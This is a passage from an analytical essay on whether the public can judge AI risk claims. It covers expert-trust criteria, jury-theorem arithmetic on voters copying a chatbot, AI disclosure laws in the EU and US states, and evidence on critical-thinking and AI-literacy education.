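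Credentials for the people who check AI systems barely exist yet. California has passed a law to certify independent AI auditors, but the state has until 1 January 2029 to get the full registry running, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

Novices can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This does not prove that the companies' analysts were wrong, because a company may pay mainly for studies of drugs it expects to do well. But readers learn little from praise in a company-funded study and a lot from criticism in one.

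The same rule helps with AI, where many of the best-informed people work for developers or depend on them for money or access. When Anthropic raised its own risk rating from "very low" to "low", it admitted something a company would usually prefer to play down. But some critics suspect that companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make the products sound powerful, or to encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Campaigners and academics also have careers and grants at stake. Levy notes that climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of having such interests, and that novices find it hard to judge whose incentives distort more. The tobacco industry, for instance, paid for genuine research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

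Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone standing in the right place on the day can see whether the astronomer was right. Some AI forecasts can be checked the same way. If an expert said in 2024 what models would be able to do by 2026, most people can look up whether the expert was right.

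Track records are much less helpful for judging forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent. The first estimate implies a 95 per cent chance of five years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 99.5 per cent chance. Five quiet years would therefore give a novice almost no reason to believe one expert over the other, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

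Experts also learn little from such a record. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* argues that real expertise develops only where cues are reliably linked to outcomes and people have the chance to learn those links. Evaluators can learn which tests predict how a model will behave next month, but nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting a catastrophe.

### Anderson's checklist

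Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic. She argues that democracy can cope with technical questions as long as citizens can judge whom to trust, and that anyone with a high school education and web access can do so. She groups her criteria for judging whom to trust under four headings.

- Expertise rises in steps, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to researchers active in the field and finally its leaders.
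- Honesty comes into doubt when someone has a conflict of interest, cherry-picks data or misrepresents opponents.
- Responsible experts submit their work to other experts and respond to criticism.
- Consensus shows up in reviews of published research, in surveys of experts and in reports by leading scientific bodies.

The most original of these is responding to criticism, because a layperson can check it without understanding the subject. In her example, a man who denies evolution says no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists the fossils that link four-legged land animals to modern whales, and the man repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the man has not answered the criticism.

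Anderson tests the criteria on climate change, using only what an ordinary search turned up around 2010. The search quickly led to a survey of scientific papers in which 75 per cent accepted that humans are warming the planet, 25 per cent took no position and none rejected it. She blames Americans' doubts on poor media, friends who all share the same politics, and people's distrust of experts whose findings conflict with their values.

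The criteria are much less useful for judging AI risk. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all have the highest level of expertise, yet they disagree. Companies and evaluators mostly publish their findings about new models in their own reports rather than in journals, so a reader who applied the criteria strictly would have to mark nearly all of them down. When there is no consensus, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement. That is sensible advice about what to believe, but governments have to decide whether to regulate AI before the experts agree, and a voter who waits for them in practice accepts whatever the current rules allow.

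Readers can still check whether a company responds to criticism. METR has said publicly what it found inadequate in Anthropic's August report, so anyone can read the next report and see whether Anthropic answers those points or just repeats its earlier claims. This takes about an hour and no technical knowledge, but an answer that only sounds responsive would also pass the test.

### What trust is built on

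Levy grants that people use criteria like these and that the criteria are the right ones. But he objects that people on both sides of a dispute use them. One person trusts a scientist who has a post at a famous university, while another distrusts the same scientist because of that post, since they distrust universities. On his account, people can use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but not to check whether they were right to trust the first ones. The criteria are therefore least useful to people who have no idea whom to trust, or who already trust the wrong people.

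He compares novices who settle disputes between experts with scientists who judge questions outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If a physicist is an unreliable judge of a dispute in virology, someone with expertise in neither field is unlikely to do better.

The comparison goes too far in one respect, because many of the facts that matter in choosing an evaluator lie outside any expert field: who paid for the review, whether the company could veto it, and whether the reviewers saw the original data. Jurkovic and colleagues stated most of these facts in plain English in their review of Anthropic's report. Knowing them can show that one reassurance deserves more weight than another, though it will not settle whether the risk is low. Levy's argument is stronger for disputes that have lasted for years, since people would already have used any simple check that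 could settle them.

He would change the signals that reach novices instead of training them. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, governments, trade associations and stock exchanges found ways to vouch for the quality of goods and the honesty of traders. He thinks the public needs something similar for knowledge, but admits that whoever ran it would be tempted to abuse it.

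### How a crowd can be right when its members mostly guess

Perhaps individual citizens do not have to choose well, as long as most of them choose slightly better than chance. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved a result now called the jury theorem. Suppose that a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability $p$ of choosing it. With 1,001 voters, the probability that the majority is right is

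$$\sum_{k=501}^{1001} \binom{1001}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{1001-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority.

| Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| 49% of the time | 26% of the time |
| 51% | 74% |
| 55% | 99.9% |

Larger groups magnify small differences in individual accuracy even more. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculates that 10,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time reach the right answer 98 per cent of the time.

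Even modest training could therefore help. A course that raised every voter's chance of being right from 49 to 51 per cent would barely show up on a test, but it would turn an electorate that is usually wrong into one that is usually right. The average gain of 0.30 standard deviations from critical thinking courses looks small for any one person, but its effect on a vote depends on whether people's remaining errors cancel out.

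In a majority vote, individual errors cancel out only if voters make different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots do not ensure this, because voters who never meet may still rely on the same evidence or the same way of seeing things. When that shared evidence is misleading, most voters can be more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters then makes a wrong majority more likely. The entry rejects the idea that very large electorates are infallible. The jury theorem also assumes that one option is correct, which may be so for "will this rule reduce accidents?" but not for "how much risk should we accept?"

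### What happens when people copy

Now suppose that 200 of the 1,001 voters copy one source, while the other 801 decide independently and are each right 55 per cent of the time. On average, about 441 of the 801 vote correctly. If the source is right, its 200 followers bring the total to about 641, and the majority is right. If the source is wrong, at least 501 of the 801 must vote correctly for the majority to be right, which has a chance of about one in 100,000. The majority is therefore right almost exactly as often as the source. If the source is right 90 per cent of the time, so is the majority, whereas the 801 voting alone would be right 99.8 per cent of the time.

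The copiers are acting sensibly, because someone who is right 55 per cent of the time does better by following a source that is right 90 per cent of the time, as Hardwig would advise. But when a fifth of the voters follow the same source, the vote as a whole becomes less accurate.

Far fewer than a fifth can be enough. If a share $c$ of voters copies a wrong source, it cancels out the average lead of the independent voters when

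$$c = \frac{2p - 1}{2p}$$

At that point the result is roughly a coin toss, and with more copiers the wrong source usually wins. The share of copiers at that point is about 2 per cent if the other voters are right 51 per cent of the time, 9 per cent if they are right 55 per cent of the time, and 17 per cent if they are right 60 per cent of the time. Training that raises the other voters from 55 to 60 per cent therefore nearly doubles the share of copiers that the electorate can withstand, even though it makes little difference in the first table, where the majority is already almost always right.

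Not all deference does this damage. Estlund shows that voters can partly defer to an opinion leader and remain independent of each other. In his example, the leader is right 80 per cent of the time, and two voters who each agree with the leader 60 per cent of the time improve from 55 to 60 per cent correct. But the example does not carry over easily to a large electorate. His two voters are right 62.5 per cent of the time when the leader is right and 50 per cent when the leader is wrong. If 1,001 people behaved like this, each making up their own mind after hearing the leader, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time, down from 99.9 per cent without a leader, even though each person would judge better.

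A popular chatbot could easily be the source. If a fifth of voters followed the same one's advice on how to vote on an AI law, the electorate would make the same mistakes as the chatbot. Competition between chatbots would help a great deal if they made different mistakes. If the 200 copiers were split equally among four chatbots, each right 90 per cent of the time and wrong independently of the others, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. But rival chatbots may well make the same mistakes on AI policy.

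Schools can produce the same problem. If every pupil in a country learns one rule for judging AI companies and the rule is misleading, millions of people will make the same mistake. This is an argument for teaching several ways of checking a claim and for letting teachers choose their own examples.

### Evidence that no training supplies

Even a public that chose its experts well would depend on what information those experts could get. In the past two years, lawmakers have begun to require the companies that build the most capable models to disclose more. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which cover transparency, safety frameworks (a company's written plan for managing serious risks) and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act also sets rules for general-purpose models.

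| | What companies must publish | What they must tell the authorities | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A summary of the data used to train each model | Technical documents on request; for the riskiest models, serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
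| New York | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Companies must register by 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Safety information, under rules similar in kind | Safety incidents | Starts in 2027 |

New York's RAISE Act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Even $3 million is a small expense for a company that large, so the law's effect will depend more on embarrassment than on the fines.

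California's law is meant to produce evidence. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies the power to verify what the companies say. Published frameworks could give citizens the track records that Goldman wanted, since anyone could compare what a company promised with what it later did.

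Much of the most useful information will not reach the public, though. California lets companies redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. Incident reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without the companies' names. Citizens will be able to learn how many serious incidents there were, but they will not be able to use the summary to decide which companies to trust.

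There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a full account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone do the same. But with each exemption, the public has to trust one more official who has seen the evidence. The laws would serve oversight better if they required the company to be named once an incident no longer posed a danger.

Officials see mainly what companies send them, and only the companies' employees can say what is missing. California's law protects employees who report a danger only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a hidden problem has to rely on other laws for protection. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

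## Can education systems deliver the training widely and soon enough?

Critical thinking lessons in schools reach the electorate only when the pupils are old enough to vote, whereas a disclosure law can start producing information within months. The lessons also have to work in ordinary classrooms, where researchers don't choose the schools or train the teachers. Universities have the longest record of trying to teach critical thinking on a large scale.

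### What four years of college add

In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, Huber and Kuncel pooled 71 research reports published over 48 years. They estimate that four years of college take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 72nd, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2015). That gain of about 0.58 standard deviations is nearly twice the 0.30 that the Abrami team found for critical thinking teaching.

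Adding more teaching of general critical thinking skills did not produce larger gains in the long run. Huber and Kuncel found that nursing students gained no more than others, even though nursing programmes list critical thinking among the skills students must develop. This is consistent with the Abrami team's results, because their studies mostly tested students soon after a course, and students who never took the course may catch up over the next few years as they write essays and argue in seminars. Some nursing programmes may also have adopted the aim without changing their teaching much. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well good courses work, but a fair guide to what happens when a whole sector adopts critical thinking as a goal, as a national policy would require.

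Yang still recommends teaching critical thinking throughout the university curriculum and training the staff who teach it. Huber concludes nearly the opposite, that teaching critical thinking takes time away from reading, writing, mathematics and technical skills. Adler's condition, that a course must be worth more than what it replaces, is hard to meet if the course produces no measurable gain by graduation.

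The 0.58 also includes some improvement that would have come with age, and nobody can say how much. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015), a blogger's review of the research, points out that most studies test students at the beginning and end of college and have no comparison group of people who did not go. It describes two better studies by Ernest Pascarella. One followed 30 students and 17 similar people outside college for a year. Both groups improved, and the students improved by 0.44 standard deviations more. But with only 47 people the margin of error is about 0.6 either way, so the true difference could be zero. The other study found that full-time students at four-year colleges gained more than part-time ones, as one would expect if college itself helps, though the two groups probably differ in other ways too. The blogger found no study that had tested people again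 after they left college.

The gains have also shrunk over the 48 years. In a review the blogger quotes, final-year students were a full standard deviation ahead of first-years in the 1980s but only half of one in the 1990s. Huber and Kuncel suggest that students may now arrive with more of these skills, or that colleges may admit more students who are not ready to learn them. They do not regard the decline as proof that colleges have become worse.

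### One test in six countries

The OECD's *Does Higher Education Teach Students to Think Critically?* covers 120,915 students in Chile, Finland, Italy, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States who took the same test, the CLA+, between 2015 and 2020. They wrote an answer to a realistic problem and then answered multiple-choice questions. Cortellini and Dawber report that students entering university averaged 1,086 points and those about to leave averaged 1,097, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. On the questions about criticising an argument, which come closest to what an overseer of AI does, students about to leave scored slightly lower than those entering (512 against 522).

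Several features of the OECD data help to explain why its figure is so much smaller. The researchers gave every country equal weight, so Britain's 155 leavers counted for as much as 47,431 American ones. Italy tested only leavers, and their low scores pulled down the leavers' average without affecting the entrants'. The published ranges imply that about 42 per cent of the Italians were at the lowest of the test's five levels, while no country had more than 27 per cent of its entrants there. Without Italy, the share of students at the third level or above rises from 47.5 per cent at entry to about 56 per cent at exit. If scores follow a bell curve, that is a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, twice the published figure.

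Scores also rose with reported effort. Leavers who said they had made a little effort on the written task averaged 1,000 points, while those who said they had done their best, only a fifth of leavers, averaged 1,174. That gap is about one standard deviation, far larger than any gain from university, although abler students may try harder. Low effort may also have contributed to Italy's low scores, since Van Damme's *Conclusions and prospects* mentions difficulties there with students' motivation and with scoring.

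Other features make the OECD figure too high. The researchers tested different people at entry and exit, so weak students who had dropped out were missing from the second group. Van Damme accepts that drop-out, growing older and learning outside university could all have contributed to the gain. He argues that a shared learning experience probably caused it, because the whole spread of scores moved up together, but all students also grow older.

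The dates of the two studies help explain why their results differ. Huber and Kuncel's average includes decades when gains were larger, while the OECD's students all took the test in 2015 or later. A university education today is probably associated with a gain of between 0.2 and 0.6. About half of the OECD's students finishing university were still at the two lowest levels, and Van Damme concludes that a degree is not a reliable sign of critical thinking.

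Results also differ between countries. *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students*, a meta-analysis, cites a 2021 study by Prashant Loyalka and colleagues that compared science and engineering undergraduates in China, India, Russia and the United States. The study found large differences in both skills and gains, and students in China, India and Russia made no gains in critical thinking over four years compared with American students. Findings from American colleges may therefore be a poor guide to universities elsewhere.

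### A school programme that shrank as it grew

Universities teach only people who enrol, so a programme for the whole public would have to start in schools. England has tested one school programme, Philosophy for Children, at two scales. A teacher shows a class a story or short film, and the pupils discuss a question it raises about truth, fairness or bullying. The American philosopher Matthew Lipman devised the approach in 1970, and a British charity, SAPERE, trains teachers to use it.

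Early studies were small but promising. Keith Topping and Steve Trickey reported in 2007 that an hour a week for 16 months had raised Dundee pupils' scores on the Cognitive Abilities Test by 0.7 standard deviations compared with a control group, and that the gain remained two years later. They started with 177 pupils and had complete data for 115.

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, then paid for a larger test. Gorard, Siddiqui and See randomly assigned 22 primary schools to start the programme in January 2013 and 26 to wait (*Philosophy for Children*, 2015). Teachers had two days of training and usually taught one session a week. After about a year, pupils in the programme had made more progress than pupils in the waiting schools in reading (0.12 standard deviations) and maths (0.10), which the researchers equated to two extra months of learning.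 On the Cognitive Abilities Test, which Topping and Trickey had used, the advantage was only 0.07, a tenth of the Dundee figure, and it came entirely from the older of the two year groups.

Even the gains in reading and maths are doubtful. The pupils in the programme had started slightly behind the control group, and at the end they were still slightly behind, by a smaller distance. Gorard and colleagues counted all of this catching up as an effect of the programme. But pupils who score low on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, whatever happens in between. A common way to allow for this is

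$$\text{effect} = (y_P - y_C) - r\,(x_P - x_C)$$

where $x$ is a group's average score at the start, $y$ its average at the end, $P$ the programme group, $C$ the control group and $r$ the correlation between pupils' scores on the two tests. For reading, the published spread of scores implies an $r$ of about 0.6. The programme group went from $-0.08$ to $-0.02$ and the control group from $0.08$ to $0.02$, so the effect is

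$$(-0.02 - 0.02) - 0.6 \times (-0.08 - 0.08) \approx 0.06$$

or half of what Gorard and colleagues reported. For maths, the same method gives about 0.04. The correction is rough, because the average of a whole school may drift back less than a single pupil's score does. The trial drew public criticism soon after publication, and the foundation defended its methods, as Camden reported in Schools Week.

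The Education Endowment Foundation found the first trial's result promising enough to pay for a second trial about four times the size. Lord, Dirie and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of philosophy for children*, compared 75 schools that used the programme with 123 that did not. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021), 3,601 pupils took part. Lord, Dirie and colleagues found no sign of a gain in reading or maths, among all pupils or among the poorer ones, who had seemed to benefit most in the first trial. The foundation gave the result its top rating for security and has no plans for a further trial.

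Two years in, 35 of the 75 schools were not running the programme at the expected level. Six of these had not started it, because they had other priorities or their senior staff had left. If the first trial's reading effect of 0.12 had been real and those 35 schools had seen no benefit, the average effect would have fallen to about 0.06, which even a trial of 198 schools might not detect. Poor delivery could therefore have hidden a small benefit, but not a large one.

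Of the teachers using the programme, 96 per cent thought their pupils had become more respectful of other people's opinions, and 93 per cent thought their pupils expressed their views more clearly. But the pupils' own survey answers were no different from those of pupils in the other schools. The survey measured each quality with a single statement, such as "I am good at explaining my ideas to other people", so it may have missed a real change. Still, a government that judged a national programme by asking its teachers would very likely conclude that it was working.

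The two trials show that a programme can weaken as it spreads, even with training, a support team and schools that had agreed to take part. A compulsory programme would also include schools that did not want it. Neither trial tested whether pupils became better at judging claims, so the results do not show that Philosophy for Children fails to teach reasoning.

Universities have a similar problem. Pasternak (2025), in *Higher education does not teach critical thinking by default*, argues for separate courses that refute false beliefs directly. Her group's survey found only 58 such undergraduate courses in the United States. Most were electives, each run by one enthusiast and unlikely to survive that person's departure. Pasternak advocates these courses, but her account fits what teachers in England's first trial said, which was that the sessions would be crowded out unless the school gave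 them a regular place on the timetable. The East African course on health claims may have done better at scale partly because it was short, with ten set lessons in one term.

### What governments have agreed to teach

Most recent policy concerns AI literacy rather than critical thinking in general. On 18 June 2026 the OECD and the European Commission presented a framework for primary and secondary schools. The Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes it as a common reference for teachers and governments. The framework contains 19 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the May 2025 draft. They asked for material that teachers could use in existing lessons, and the final version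 offers that instead of a new subject.

Sharing responsibility for the framework among teachers makes it easier to adopt but also easier to neglect, since each teacher can assume that a colleague is covering it. Much of the content would help with oversight, because pupils are supposed to learn how human values shape AI systems, consider fairness, transparency and accountability, and decide when not to use AI. But a pupil can learn to use a chatbot responsibly without asking how its maker knows that it is safe. The framework is also voluntary, so how much of it reaches pupils will depend on national ministries and schools.

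International tests may give ministries a reason to act. PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy in its 2029 round, which will cover more than 90 countries and economies, according to ACER, the Australian organisation running it. The OECD has released a first draft of the test plan, *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), which is subject to revision. The expert group includes Jon Roozenbeek, who helped create the *Bad News* game. Media & Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework* says that many countries are already investing in media and AI literacy, and that there is a need to understand how well these efforts work.

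The OECD published the first results of the 2025 PISA round about a year after pupils took the test. At that pace, the first results on media and AI literacy will appear around 2030, when most of the pupils tested will be 16 or 17. A smaller international study, ICILS, will give 13- and 14-year-olds tasks on AI in 2028, according to IEA (2025), which runs the study. Both tests can show which countries' pupils do well, but not whether those countries' lessons were the cause.

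Since February 2025, companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them have had a legal duty under the EU's AI Act to address the AI literacy of their employees and others who operate the systems for them. The duty does not extend to the public. If a council uses AI to sort housing applications, for example, the duty covers the official who runs the system but not the families who apply.

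The EU has since weakened this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with measures to encourage literacy (Digital Watch, *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*). Members of the European Parliament wanted to keep a duty on companies and have the Commission and national governments support AI literacy in the wider population (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level (AI Campus, *EU AI Act*, 2026).

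### What schools have started to teach

Some governments have moved faster than the international bodies, and their programmes differ a good deal.

- Estonia began its AI Leap programme in September 2025. It planned to give 20,000 pupils in years 10 and 11 access to AI tools and to train 3,000 teachers. The programme relies on commercial chatbots, so the companies that pupils might later have to judge also supply the classroom tools.
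- The United Arab Emirates made AI a subject in state schools from kindergarten to the final year in 2025, with about 1,000 teachers. The lessons fit into an existing computing course, and one of the seven topics is policy and community engagement.
- Beijing has required its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since autumn 2025. In China, of course, nobody expects these lessons to prepare pupils for democratic oversight.
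- England is moving more slowly. In November 2025 the government said it would make citizenship compulsory in primary schools, including media literacy, and it plans to start teaching a revised curriculum in September 2028.

None of these governments waited for a randomised trial of the kind the East African researchers ran, so there is little basis for predicting what pupils will gain. The required hours appear sufficient, since the East African course took less than seven hours in all, and Beijing requires more than that in a single year. But the East African course taught nine specific ideas and the researchers tested pupils on them, whereas an AI course can easily fill eight hours with how neural networks learn and how to write a good prompt.

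Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle either. Philosophy for Children cost about £16 per pupil per year in the first English trial, not counting cover for absent teachers. At that price, teaching one UK year group would cost roughly £13 million a year. Finding enough teachers would be harder. A year group fills about 26,000 classes of 30, so the country would need some 6,600 trained teachers if each took four classes. Each would need the two- or three-day workshop that the East African teachers had, and schools would have to replace those who left.

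### How quickly trained pupils change an electorate

Even if a country solved all these problems and taught every pupil a course as effective as the East African one, only new adults would have taken it. Official statistics record 794,383 births in the UK in 2008. Those children turned 18 in 2026 and make up 1.47 per cent of the country's roughly 54 million adults. Migration and early deaths change the figure a little.

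If $n$ year groups have taken the course, each makes up a share $s$ of adults and each keeps a gain of $g$ points in its pass rate, the pass rate of all adults rises by

$$n \cdot s \cdot g$$

In the East African trials, the pass rate after a year was 25.6 points higher among trained pupils than among untrained pupils. Training ten year groups, each 1.47 per cent of adults, would therefore raise the adult pass rate by $10 \times 0.0147 \times 25.6 \approx 3.8$ points. If adults started at the untrained pupils' rate of 28.7 per cent, about 32.5 per cent would pass.

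The table assumes that England's timetable applies to the whole UK, that pupils take the course at about 15 and that the first of them turn 18 in 2031.

| Year | Trained share of adults | Rise in the adult pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 7% | 1.9 |
| 2040 | 15% | 3.8 |
| 2050 | 29% | 7.5 |
| 2064 | 50% | 12.8 |

Even these figures are optimistic. They assume that nobody forgets after the first year, although the gap shrank by almost a quarter in that year. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, the rise in 2040 would be just over 1 point. Forgetting usually slows down, so the actual rise is probably between the two estimates. If only 40 of every 75 schools taught the course properly, as in the larger English trial, the 3.8 points would fall to about 2. Young adults also vote less than older people in most countries, so trained people would cast a smaller share of the votes than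 the table suggests. A pass in the trials showed only a basic grasp of health claims, and judging a risk report takes much more than that.

The calculation is not a reason against teaching pupils. They will be adults for sixty years, and starting later would only delay the benefits. But a school programme that begins now can have little effect on elections in the next decade, when governments will probably make many of the important decisions about AI.

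### Teaching adults instead

Adults can vote as soon as they finish a course. To match what schools could add by 2040, a course as effective as the East African one would have to reach about 15 per cent of the UK's adults, or 8 million people. With 20 people in each group, it would have to run about 400,000 times, and attendance would be voluntary.

Online courses reach more people. In 2018 the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched a free course called *Elements of AI*, aiming to teach the basics to 1 per cent of Finns. More than a million people around the world have since signed up. Enrolment figures don't measure how many people finish the course, or whether those who do become better at judging what AI companies tell them. But the example shows that in a small country, a course can quickly reach as many people as schools do by teaching most of a year group.

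There is little evidence that courses teach adults to think critically. The Abrami team found no clear effect on adults. The East African teachers are the most encouraging case, but they went on to teach the material to a class, which people on a public course would not do. Adults who sign up are also likely to be the ones who already know most, so voluntary courses would tend to miss the people who could gain most.

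Workplaces reach many adults who would never choose a course, and the EU's AI literacy duty already gives employers a reason to train their staff. Employers will mostly teach people to use their own systems safely, which is narrower than what a citizen needs. But a council official who runs a housing system, for example, is well placed to notice when it treats people unfairly. An extra lesson on how such systems fail and how to report failures would take each employee an hour and could be useful the same week.
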